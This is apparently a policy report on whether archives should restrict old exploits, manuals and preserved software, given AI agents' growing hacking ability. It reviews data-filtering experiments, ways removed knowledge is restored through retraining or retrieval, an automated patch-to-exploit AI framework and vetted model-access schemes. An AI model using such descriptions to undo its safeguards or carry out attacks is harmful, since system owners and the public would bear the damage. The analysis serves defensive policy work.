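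The evidence of a rise in attacks is recent and somewhat inconsistent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published on 3 November, reported that officials had seen a surge in newly found vulnerabilities but not yet a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true if attackers have begun to use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway, or if the first relied on older data.

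The agency's forecasts have more to do with old software. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities in systems without the latest fixes. Computer Weekly reported a further prediction that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI "at scale" against known vulnerabilities in legacy technology, across the systems behind essential services. Old manuals and programs for legacy equipment are the most likely to be hard to find outside an archive. But neither forecast is evidence that attackers have used one, and the known vulnerabilities are in current public databases, however old the equipment is.

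### Google's report on patches and exploits

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, described attackers who use AI to turn new security patches into exploits. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) explains that the attackers' AI framework continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement. It looked for the flaw that the patch had removed, wrote an exploit and ran it, with no human involved.

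Comparing the versions before and after a patch is useful to an agent, as the *CyberBinGym* results showed. But an attacker doesn't need a historical archive to do this, because the unpatched version was the current one until the patch came out. A short delay before most users update is enough to make the exploit valuable.

Google found the framework, along with data stolen from victims, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing hidden access on websites, so some or all of the data may have been stolen with those older methods instead. A note in the configuration file called the framework a pilot, and the published details do not show how many of its exploits worked.

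The speed of other recent attacks also suggests that attackers can manage without stored exploits. In late August 2026, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days, so an archive of old exploits cannot have contained one for either flaw. Security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws' disclosure, according to Riley. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably also relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations.

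Google expects attackers to use AI more efficiently against known vulnerabilities than against zero-days. A patch narrows the search to the code that changed, whereas an agent looking for a zero-day may have to examine a whole program. This is as true of a ten-year-old patch as of yesterday's, but most owners will have installed the older one or replaced the software. The exceptions are legacy systems and forgotten copies, like the forks that Lefeuvre and colleagues found. If the maker has withdrawn the old versions, an attacker might need an archive to compare the code before and after the patch. Neither Riley nor Markovic describes an attack that used an archive in this way.

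## Experiments that remove material from training data

Developers can leave the archived material out of a model's training data and then test how an agent using that model performs. Attack reports cannot show this. Researchers have run such experiments on biology and medicine and found large effects. No study found so far has compared the hacking ability of otherwise identical models trained with and without exploits.

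In filtering, a program checks the training data for unwanted content and removes what it finds before training begins. It can miss some unwanted text and remove useful text by mistake. The main alternative is unlearning, in which developers train the model on everything and then adjust its parameters to suppress certain knowledge. Unlearning takes less computation, but much of the knowledge usually remains, and a little further training can bring it back. Unlearning experiments also provide less evidence about the effect of archives, because the model was still trained on the material.

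### Removing documents about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data without text related to biological threats. The filter first searched each document for terms from a blocklist, and about 92% of documents passed. The stricter version removed all the rest. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to review the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

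The researchers measured the models' knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on that part, so the researchers left out questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and in that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

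Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore, which matters most for open-weight models. The filtered models still contained little of it after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. The retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the computing power required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect a lack of suitable text to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

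That obstacle is much smaller in hacking. Cyber-Zero collected thousands of write-ups from public sources, and training on them improved open-weight models. Public archives could therefore make a filter for hacking knowledge easier to undo than one for biology. How much easier is uncertain, because the Cyber-Zero models had already been trained on a large part of the web. A model trained without any hacking material might need far more than a few thousand write-ups.

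### Supplying the missing text in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use the missing information if it was in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well with the abstract, which showed that they could still read and apply facts they lacked.

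Similarly, an agent that can search an archive could find an exploit while working, even if a developer had removed every exploit from its training data. Retrieval would probably restore less ability in hacking than it did in this test, where the answer was in the text. The agents in CTF-Dojo apparently failed about four in ten puzzles even with a matching write-up. A filtered model might also not know what to search for.

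Combining filtering with an unlearning method made the models much worse at using the supplied text. But no defence in the study withstood the combination of retraining and supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so a model that only repeats what it finds would give them little extra help. This argument is weaker for an agent, which can also adapt an exploit it finds and carry out the attack.

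### Removing single words

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. For example, the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous subjects because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any truly dangerous ability. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

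They report that this caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. From the results of unfiltered models, they estimated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a moderate gap in prediction can correspond to an enormous gap in computation. The 7,000-fold figure therefore does not mean that the filtered model was 7,000 times worse at medicine. The exact number is also uncertain, because Rathi and Radford probably had to extend the trend below their smallest model. They describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, which is much less than 7,000-fold.

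The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. Retraining it to the unfiltered model's level took about 13 times as much medical text as reversing a leading unlearning method. An attacker would not need 7,000 times the computation to restore the knowledge.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool.

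Later work by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), *DETER*, made the knowledge even harder to restore by combining filtering with active suppression during training. With this combination, a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. They list hacking among the dangers that motivate the work, but they too tested medical knowledge.

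### Tests on cybersecurity

WMDP also has a cybersecurity part, WMDP-Cyber, with 1,987 questions according to *ICCU* (2026). Researchers have mostly used it to test methods that suppress knowledge in models that are already trained. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), for example, a method that alters a model's internal signals while it runs lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. The model had still learned the material, and the test did not measure whether it could carry out an attack.

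The questions are also a poor measure of dangerous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that the researchers reviewed 128 of them and judged 20 harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions.

WMDP comes with collections of texts that are supposed to contain the dangerous knowledge, and *SHRED* (2026) checked whether these texts cover the benchmark's questions. In biology, 92.9% of the correct answers shared at least one keyword with the texts, compared with only 46.1% in cybersecurity. The check is crude because it counted only words of at least seven characters and some matches were coincidences. Still, it suggests that a model could learn many of the cybersecurity answers elsewhere, so removing these texts from the training data might change its score very little.

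*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to filtering out hacking knowledge. It tested four removable subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It compared ordinary filtering with the paper's own method, GRAM, which stores each subject in a separate part of the model that a developer can switch off. A developer could switch the cybersecurity part on for trusted defenders and off for everyone else.

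Both methods made models worse at predicting text on the removed subjects while largely preserving their performance on other text. The effect grew with model size, up to five billion parameters. But the cybersecurity material consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, and made up only 0.25% of the training data. Ordinary code and general web pages stayed in the training data. Roland and colleagues averaged the results over the removed subjects and measured only text prediction, so the effect on hacking ability is unknown.

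One of their results may matter especially for security, where harmful text is hard to identify. When only half of the training data had subject labels, the filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model did only as well as an ordinary model at 60%. A filter that misses half of the relevant documents evidently leaves most of the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had already found, using Wikipedia's biology articles, that a related method tolerates wrong labels.

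### Models whose developers held hacking material back

Some developers have tried to limit hacking ability in full-size models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company says it excluded exploit collections, malware source code and practical attack methods from the training data. It tested Beam on 50 unpublished CTF challenges from Irregular, so the model could not have memorized the solutions.

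Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It ranked second among the open-weight models compared on the hard challenges, but failed the single expert one. If the exclusion was thorough, a model can become a fairly capable hacker without training on exploit collections. But the same report describes filtering for individual kinds of harm as future work, so it is unclear how much hacking material the company removed.

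Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy challenges, so Beam was relatively weak on routine attacks, yet it was relatively strong on hard ones. A model that had to reason without a stock of known exploits might show this pattern. Beam's training to refuse hacking requests could also have made it fail some easy challenges, and with 14 challenges at each of these levels, the pattern could be chance. Reflection AI did not train a second Beam on unfiltered data, so it is unknown how many more challenges that version would have solved.

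Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability during training. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the new model as similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking but better overall. The effort may have prevented an improvement in hacking that would otherwise have come with general progress.

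Claude Opus 5 is a more suggestive case. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic deliberately avoided training the model on hacking tasks. Opus 5 matches Claude Mythos 5 on many general tests but is worse at combining several exploits into one attack. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 also does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its hacking tests. Avoiding the training probably contributed to these gaps, but the models differ in other ways. Leaving out practice tasks is also different from leaving out documents, and Opus 5's training data may have included as many old exploits as Mythos's did.

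### Why hacking may differ from biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents. It seems to work less well on general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text. Hacking involves both precise facts, such as the details of a particular exploit, and general skills, such as reading code and noticing a mistake. Those general skills come from millions of ordinary programming documents.

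A filter would also have trouble separating attack from defence. Instructions for preventing a memory error usually include how the error arises, and owners and attackers can learn about a flaw from the same security advisory. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible with any method when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily. Biology has this problem too, but programming is one of the main uses of language models, so a developer would be especially reluctant to remove a large part of the programming material.

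An agent can also learn facts missing from its training data by studying its target. It can run a program, try an input and see what happens, whereas a model that lacks a fact about a virus usually cannot do the laboratory work to discover it. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 without using the vulnerability that the task described. In most of these cases, the agent had found a nearby, more powerful flaw while studying the one it was given. The agents may still have relied on patterns from old exploits.

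General skill may be enough to attack a common program with available source code, but not a rare device with an undocumented design. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) observes that puzzles designed to resist AI become easier for it as write-ups enter the training data. Attacks on web browsers, which have a large public research literature, became feasible for AI sooner than attacks on niche targets with little documentation. This fits the view that documents in the training data matter, but models also improved generally over the same period, and niche targets may be harder for other reasons.

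Filtering rare documents out of training data may do little to reduce an agent's hacking ability, even if those documents help it hack. A model may have learned little from a page that exists in only one copy, so an agent would depend more on finding the page during the attack, which filtering the training data does not prevent.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would compare three models that differ only in their training data. The first would be trained on all of the data. The second would be trained without exploits, write-ups and vulnerability records, including copies on other sites. The third would be trained without an equal amount of ordinary technical text, because a model might get worse just from having less training data. All three would then receive the same training as agents. The effect of the hacking material would be the third model's success rate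 on hacking tasks minus the second's.

The models would need to be tested both on vulnerabilities described in the removed records and on new flaws in unfamiliar programs. If the second model did worse only on the described vulnerabilities, that would suggest the material mainly supplies facts to recall. If it also did worse on the new flaws, that would suggest old exploits teach methods that transfer. If it did as well as the third model on both, that would suggest its ability comes from general skill. Repeating the tests with a search tool would show how much of any lost ability the model regains when it can look things up.

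The main obstacle is the cost of training models large enough to hack well, since a small model would fail nearly every realistic attack with or without the material. GRAM could reduce this cost, because one training run replaced five in Roland and colleagues' tests, but the result only approximates a model that never saw the material.

Measuring the effect of a single archive would be even harder. A model trained without the archive would lose only the documents that exist nowhere else, and the effect might show up only in attacks on the obscure systems those documents describe.

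## Whether archives should restrict this material

Archive staff have to set access rules even though nobody has measured how much a single collection adds to an agent's hacking ability. They can at least work out whether a rule would stop agents from being trained on the material, retrieving it, or studying a preserved program, and which readers the rule would disadvantage.

### Six possible policies

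The table lists the policies from mildest to strictest. Their effects are inferred from how agents obtain material, because no study found so far has tested these policies on an archive.

| Policy | Effect on the routes to an agent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | leaves all three open | nobody who uses the archive |
| Limits on bulk download | hinders training and searches of a whole collection, but not single lookups | researchers who study whole collections |
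| Exclusion of AI crawlers | keeps material out of some training data and hinders some retrieval | historians, teachers and defenders who work with AI tools |
| Delayed release | closes all three until the release date | defenders and teachers who need the material sooner |
| Access for vetted users | closes all three to everybody else | hobbyists, students and independent researchers, and the staff who check applications |
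| Removal | closes all three, for this copy only | everybody who used the material |

None of these policies changes a model that has already learned the material.

A limit on bulk download would hardly affect a historian who reads a few manuals a day or a teacher who sets an old CTF puzzle. It could have stopped Lefeuvre and colleagues, who traced flaws and fixes through Software Heritage's entire archive, unless the archive had made an exception. The limit would also not prevent the use that seems to help agents most. In the experiments with write-ups and stored exploits, old material helped when it matched the target exactly, and an agent can get a single matching document without bulk download.

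Archives can use a text file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers not to collect their material. Established developers may comply, but the file cannot stop anyone who ignores it. Technical blocks are stronger, though an agent using an ordinary web browser can be hard to distinguish from a person. A block that worked would also stop the agents that defenders use to look up old advisories.

People who report vulnerabilities already normally delay publishing the details. When Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of flaws that Mythos Preview had found, they promised to publish them no later than 135 days after telling the software's makers. Delay works if owners install a fix in the meantime. It helps less than it used to, because researchers with language models produced working exploits for the PaperCut flaws within a day of disclosure. Most archived material is also far older than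 any such delay. For equipment that will never get a fix, delay would protect owners only if it lasted until the last of them stopped using the equipment.

Vetting lets an archive serve engineers and scholars while turning away strangers, but a single approved reader can pass on a copy. Vetting also changes the character of a public archive, whose readers have usually not had to identify themselves or explain their interest.

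Archive staff can remove a document by withdrawing it from public view and keeping it in storage, or by deleting it. A later director can reverse a withdrawal, but deletion is permanent if no other copy exists. Deletion hinders an attacker no more than secure storage would.

### The NHS England closures

The best-documented attempt to hide public material from AI involved current source code, not an archive. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, had published much of its code on GitHub so that other organisations could reuse it. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes new staff guidance that made every code repository private by default from 11 May 2026. A team could keep a repository public only if it had an exceptional need and the Engineering Board agreed. Teams had to declare the exemptions they wanted by 6 May.

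The guidance named Mythos as an example of models that can take in and reason about large amounts of code. According to the guidance, public repositories expose design decisions and configuration details as well as code. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while NHS England assessed the effect of "rapid developments in AI models", and that the organisation would still publish code where there was a clear need.

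NHS England may have been responding to specific vulnerabilities. Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, report that the closures followed vulnerabilities reported to it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. They also object that NHS England published no threat model, an account of who might attack and how. Saif Abed, a founding partner of a cybersecurity advisory firm, told Digital Health News that the closure was a sensible temporary step. He expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow.

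Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's digital unit, argued against the closures in shkspr.mobi's *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026). He wrote that most of the repositories hold data sets, guidance, internal tools and page designs that could not realistically lead to a security incident. He recalled that NHSX had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app as soon as the app was available, and that the open code caused no incidents even though millions of people installed the app and hostile states took an interest in it. He also argued that AI developers had probably copied the NHS code already, and that AI tools work just as well on finished programs and running websites.

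In *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026), the campaign group Free Software Foundation Europe agreed about the copies and added that closing the code keeps out independent experts who would have reported problems.

Eden's claim that source code makes no difference to AI tools is probably too strong. Britain's Government Digital Service and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took a more moderate view in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, published on 14 May. They accepted that source code reduces an attacker's uncertainty and speeds up analysis, and that AI may increase this advantage. But they judged the advantage usually small compared with the danger from the flaws themselves and from slow repairs. The guidance refers to user research for this judgement but does not measure the advantage.

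The two departments told public bodies to keep code open by default. A team that wants an exception should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what they would gain from publication, and a realistic path to harm. The exception should be narrow, have an end date and need periodic reapproval. The departments also warned that closure is hard to reverse, because programmers who work in private stop preparing their code for outside readers, so publishing it safely takes more and more work.

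NHS England did not change course. Kimmich and John report that counts of the closed repositories in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. In November, Näder reported in *Public code does not stay public by itself* (2026) that at least 152 more had disappeared since the start of September. About a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had stopped being public since May, including code for vaccination and screening services and for producing health statistics.

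Many of the withdrawn files are still easy to find. Eden helped back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow others to republish the code. Another volunteer, known as Jonty, keeps a public list of repositories that British government bodies have deleted, along with copies. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) examines Jonty's collection and reports finding web code, data analysis and odd pieces of server software, but no state secrets.

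These copies weaken the case for closure but don't defeat it. A copy made in May lacks the code that NHS programmers wrote in June, and it describes the running service less accurately as they change the software. Closure may therefore protect new code even though it came too late for the old. A manual from 1995 doesn't change, though, and if the equipment it describes hasn't changed either, a copy made before the archive restricted access is still as useful as the original. Late restriction is therefore less effective for an archive than for a live project. This comparison is an inference, since the dispute over the NHS code did not deal with archives.

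### What AI scans of government code add to the dispute

Two scans of British government code give each side some support. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search public repositories for vulnerabilities. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on model use, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some findings were already known or were harmless because of other protections. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

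The low price of the scans supports NHS England's worry, because an attacker could have scanned the same repositories for a similar sum. But publication also made the defensive work easier. The code had already passed a review before it became public, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little further checking. The Centre plans to extend the scans to closed code, which suggests that owners can scan their code without publishing it, though outsiders can scan only what is published.

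*Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) describes the second scan, which was run by an outsider. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used Claude models to scan 349 codebases from 33 public organisations, and found security problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, had left a working login credential in public view for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of its internal document sites.

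Because the code was open, Nesbitt-Smith could find the credential, but so could anyone else for 18 months. The remedy, as with the keys in Common Crawl, was to cancel the credential rather than hide the page. The government's guidance also treats the credential as the problem, since it forbids passwords and keys in any repository, public or private.

Fixing the flaw is sound advice, but archive staff can seldom follow it themselves. A public body such as NHS England can repair its own software instead of hiding it. An archive does not run the systems its documents describe, and it usually cannot repair them or find out who still owns one.

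### News publishers and the Internet Archive

News publishers have imposed the largest recent restrictions on an archive, for reasons unrelated to hacking. They are stopping the Internet Archive from saving their pages because they don't want AI companies to take articles from the Wayback Machine without paying. In late 2025, The New York Times introduced what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. A representative of the newspaper, quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*, objected that the service gives AI companies unauthorised access to the paper's content. Reddit also blocks the archive, which Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* attributes to Reddit's wish to sell its forum posts to AI companies.

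WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* reported in April 2026 that 23 major news sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler. Techdirt quotes a Nieman Lab article that put the number of news sites at 241. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that the number of local outlets alone has since reached 340.

The publishers have some evidence for their concern. The Next Web mentions a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Internet Archive data in major AI training sets. Techdirt replies that publishers are giving up the historical record over a fear, not a proven harm. Both points can be true, because the analysis shows that archived pages reached the training data but not that any publisher lost money as a result.

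The harm to readers from restricting archives is easier to see. B. J. Mendelson edits a local newsletter in a part of New York State where many newspapers have closed, and he relies on archived articles from publications that no longer exist. If the newspapers that now block the archive also close, nobody will have such copies of their articles to consult.

The Guardian chose a milder restriction. It lets the crawler save its pages but keeps them out of the archive's interface for automated requests and filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages. Readers lose access for now, but the archive could show the pages later. The Internet Archive prefers to control how visitors use the collection. In its *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine*, Graham describes a service for human readers that limits the rate of requests, filters traffic and watches for new patterns of scraping.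 The archive also restricts bulk downloads and works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor bots.

These measures protect articles from AI developers, but the same controls would work on old security advisories or manuals. The dispute also suggests a risk for archives that stay completely open. If makers of industrial equipment decided that web archives help attackers, they could follow the publishers and stop archives from saving their support pages. That would damage the record more than limits on readers would, because an archive can lift a limit later but cannot save a page that has gone. No source found so far reports an equipment maker doing this, so the risk is an inference.

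### Rules for exploits, training data and malware

GitHub changed its rules on exploits after a dispute in 2021. That March, it took down a researcher's demonstration exploit for flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server, while attackers were breaking into servers whose owners had not yet installed the fix. Microsoft owns GitHub, and some security researchers suspected the company was protecting its own product. In June, GitHub revised its policy to explicitly allow exploits and malware posted for research. But it banned using the site to deliver attacks, for instance by storing malware that victims' computers download.

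The revised policy also lets GitHub restrict a particular item if attackers are abusing it very widely through the site. GitHub normally does this by requiring visitors to log in, and removes the item only as a last resort. The rule depends on how people are using an exploit, not on how dangerous it could be. An archive could do the same for material that attackers are downloading during a current campaign. This would do little to stop an agent from quietly retrieving material, because staff couldn't tell it apart from any other visitor.

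In a 2023 statement, Software Heritage set three conditions for training language models on its archive: developers should release the models under an open licence, identify exactly which code they used, and let programmers exclude their work before training starts. The aims are shared benefit, transparency and consent. The first condition works against security, because anybody can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. A developer that met this condition could not restrict a capable hacking model to vetted users. The conflict between open release and vetted access is an inference from the two policies, which were written for different purposes.

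Archives can also remove the destructive parts of malware and display the rest. The Internet Archive did this for the Malware Museum, a collection of computer viruses from the 1980s and 1990s that it opened in 2016. Visitors run the altered viruses in an emulator to see the animations and messages that once appeared on infected machines. A historian studying how a virus spread may still need the original code. The method would not suit exploits, because little is left of an exploit once the harmful part is removed.

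### Restricting the model instead

AI companies can restrict access to a model that is able to hack, whichever documents that ability came from. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It had no plans to offer the model to the general public. Carlini and colleagues explain that they expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if companies release models carelessly. A limited release gives defenders time to repair the most important systems.

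Access has widened since then. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that more than 200 companies and governments could use the model by June 2026. In October, Anthropic split its program for vetted security professionals into three levels, which give approved users fewer automatic refusals. The model's successor, Mythos 5.2, is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

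*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme at OpenAI. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who pass a check can use the same model for work such as analysing malware and testing whether a fix works. A smaller group, under stronger verification and monitoring, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on test systems. OpenAI trained this first version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

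In one of OpenAI's examples, an ordinary user asks for an exploit for a published vulnerability, and the default model refuses or offers a harmless alternative, such as checking which versions contain the flaw. A vetted defender gets the exploit. Because the CVE record is public either way, OpenAI can limit what its own model does with the record without restricting who can read it. An archive has no means of limiting what a model does with its material.

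A model provider can also see more of what a user wants. It has the user's account, often a payment record, and the text of the requests, while an archive may know only that somebody opened a scanned manual. Restrictions on the model also cover flaws that no document describes. For these reasons, restricting the model looks better than restricting archives, though this comparison is an inference.

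Restricting AI models also has drawbacks. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had been deliberately cautious with its model Fable 5, so some legitimate security work might be blocked. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. A small firm or a volunteer who maintains old software may find it harder to get access than a bank does.

The restriction also doesn't last long. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* notes that GPT-5.5 was already on general release when AISI found it comparable to Mythos Preview. Kimmich and John cite a July 2026 AISI analysis that compared open-weight models with leading closed ones on hacking tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. In 2025 the gap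 had been six to ten months. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's monitoring. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that cheap models with strong hacking ability were "around the corner".

A lead of a few months is valuable for software that receives fixes, although Anthropic reported in May that people could not verify and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. The lead is worth much less for a machine that will never receive a fix, because control over the leading models no longer protects the machine's owner once an open-weight model can attack it. If archives can help limit attacks, it is most likely on equipment of this kind.

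### The main arguments and the replies to them

Most of the published arguments concern live code or AI models. Applying them to archives is an inference throughout this part of the debate.

Supporters of restriction can argue that searching a large collection used to take people time and skill, which gave some protection to systems whose weaknesses were described deep in old documents. An agent can read thousands of pages for a small sum, as the government scans did with code. Defenders of open access can answer that attackers can get the best-known material in bulk without the archive, since exploit collections have circulated inside security toolkits since the days of milw0rm. They can also argue that the results are hard to sort, because the Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. This second argument is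 only partly convincing, because an attacker who doesn't mind failing can let the agent try each idea instead of checking it.

A limit on bulk downloads is the natural compromise, since it slows this kind of search without affecting ordinary readers. But it slows the search only for documents that nobody has yet copied in bulk.

The strongest objection to restricting material that was once popular is that other copies exist. This objection is weak for a scan with no other known copy, although staff can rarely be sure that it is the only one, because retired engineers keep manuals in their garages and manufacturers keep them in their files. A state-backed attacker may be able to get a document from such a source, whereas a criminal with an agent and a small budget would probably move on to another target. Restriction may therefore stop attackers who look for easy victims but not those with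 a particular target.

Schneier on Security expects AI to make software safer in the long run, because companies will find and repair flaws before they release a program. But the same essay says that many systems can't be patched, that owners neglect many others, and that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. Old equipment in a water plant or a hospital may stay at risk until somebody replaces it.

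Equipment that can't be patched provides the strongest argument for restricting manuals, but also for keeping them available to defenders. An owner who can't install a fix has to separate the machine from the network, watch it for odd behaviour, or plan its replacement, and all three are easier with the manual. A vetting scheme could still serve that owner, if the owner knows the manual exists and has time to apply. During a breakdown, waiting two weeks for access is nearly as bad as having no manual. An archive that restricts a manual should at least keep its catalogue entry public and answer urgent requests quickly.

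Opponents can also argue that restriction comes too late because agents now find flaws without help. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. If an agent can write its own exploit, hiding an old one achieves little. This argument is strongest for programs that the agent can read or run, as Mythos Preview could. An agent that attacks an undocumented controller over a network has much less to study, and each experiment on a live machine may alert the owner. So the ability to find flaws unaided weakens the case for hiding exploits more than the case for hiding rare manuals. It may even make preserved programs more sensitive than exploits, if the archive has the only copy of a program that is still in use somewhere.

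The last dispute is over how restriction would affect historians. Supporters can argue that historians would only have to wait, since documents would be withheld rather than destroyed. The NHS closures give reason to doubt such promises, because NHS England called them temporary and was still withdrawing code six months later. An archive may have even less reason to revisit an old decision, since none of its staff need the restricted document for daily work. It may also run out of money or lose the person who knew why the document was sensitive. A fixed end date reduces this risk, because the document becomes public again unless somebody makes a new case for restricting it.

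### An exploit and a manual

Whether an archive should restrict an item depends a lot on the item, as two hypothetical examples show. The first is an exploit for a flaw in a common server program. The maker published a fix eight years ago, and the exploit is in several collections and on hundreds of other pages. The second is a service manual for an industrial controller that some plants still use. The controller's maker has gone out of business, and the only known copy of the manual is a scan in one archive.

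| Question | The exploit | The manual |
|---|---|---|
| How many copies exist? | hundreds, and models have probably trained on some | one known copy |
| Does the target still run? | only on neglected servers and in forgotten copies of the code | yes, in a small number of plants |
| What does the item add? | a tested method, which a strong agent could often write itself | facts about the device that are hard to learn in another way |
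| Who else needs it? | security testers, teachers, and owners checking that a fix works | maintenance engineers, plant security staff and historians |

The number of copies matters more than it may seem to. Suppose a document gives an agent an uplift of u if the agent would otherwise have no copy, and let q be the chance that it would fail to find one elsewhere. If the agent is certain to find the archive's copy, then

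uplift from the archive's copy = q × u.

For the exploit, u might be 40 percentage points, since a tested exploit for the exact target can help a lot. With so many copies in circulation, q might be 1%, so the archive's copy adds 0.4 points. For the manual, u might be only 15 points, because the agent still has to find a weakness and use it. If q is 80%, the archive's copy adds 12 points, 30 times as much as for the exploit. All these numbers are invented.

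The archive should leave the exploit open. Withdrawing it would protect almost nobody, because other copies would remain available, and it would take a useful example away from teachers and from owners who want to test their own servers. Vetting or delay would not affect those copies either. If every collection removed the exploit together, q would rise, but the collections would also have to persuade hundreds of unrelated websites to do the same. Owners of the neglected servers would gain far more from a reminder to install the fix.

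Whether to restrict the manual is harder to decide. A good first step is to write the kind of threat model that the British government asks of its own departments, because the archive would have to describe a realistic attack. If plants keep the controller off any network, or if an intruder who reached it could operate it without instructions, the manual would be of little help to an attacker and should stay open. If the controller is reachable and the manual contains something like a factory-set password that owners cannot change, a harmful attack using the manual is much more credible.

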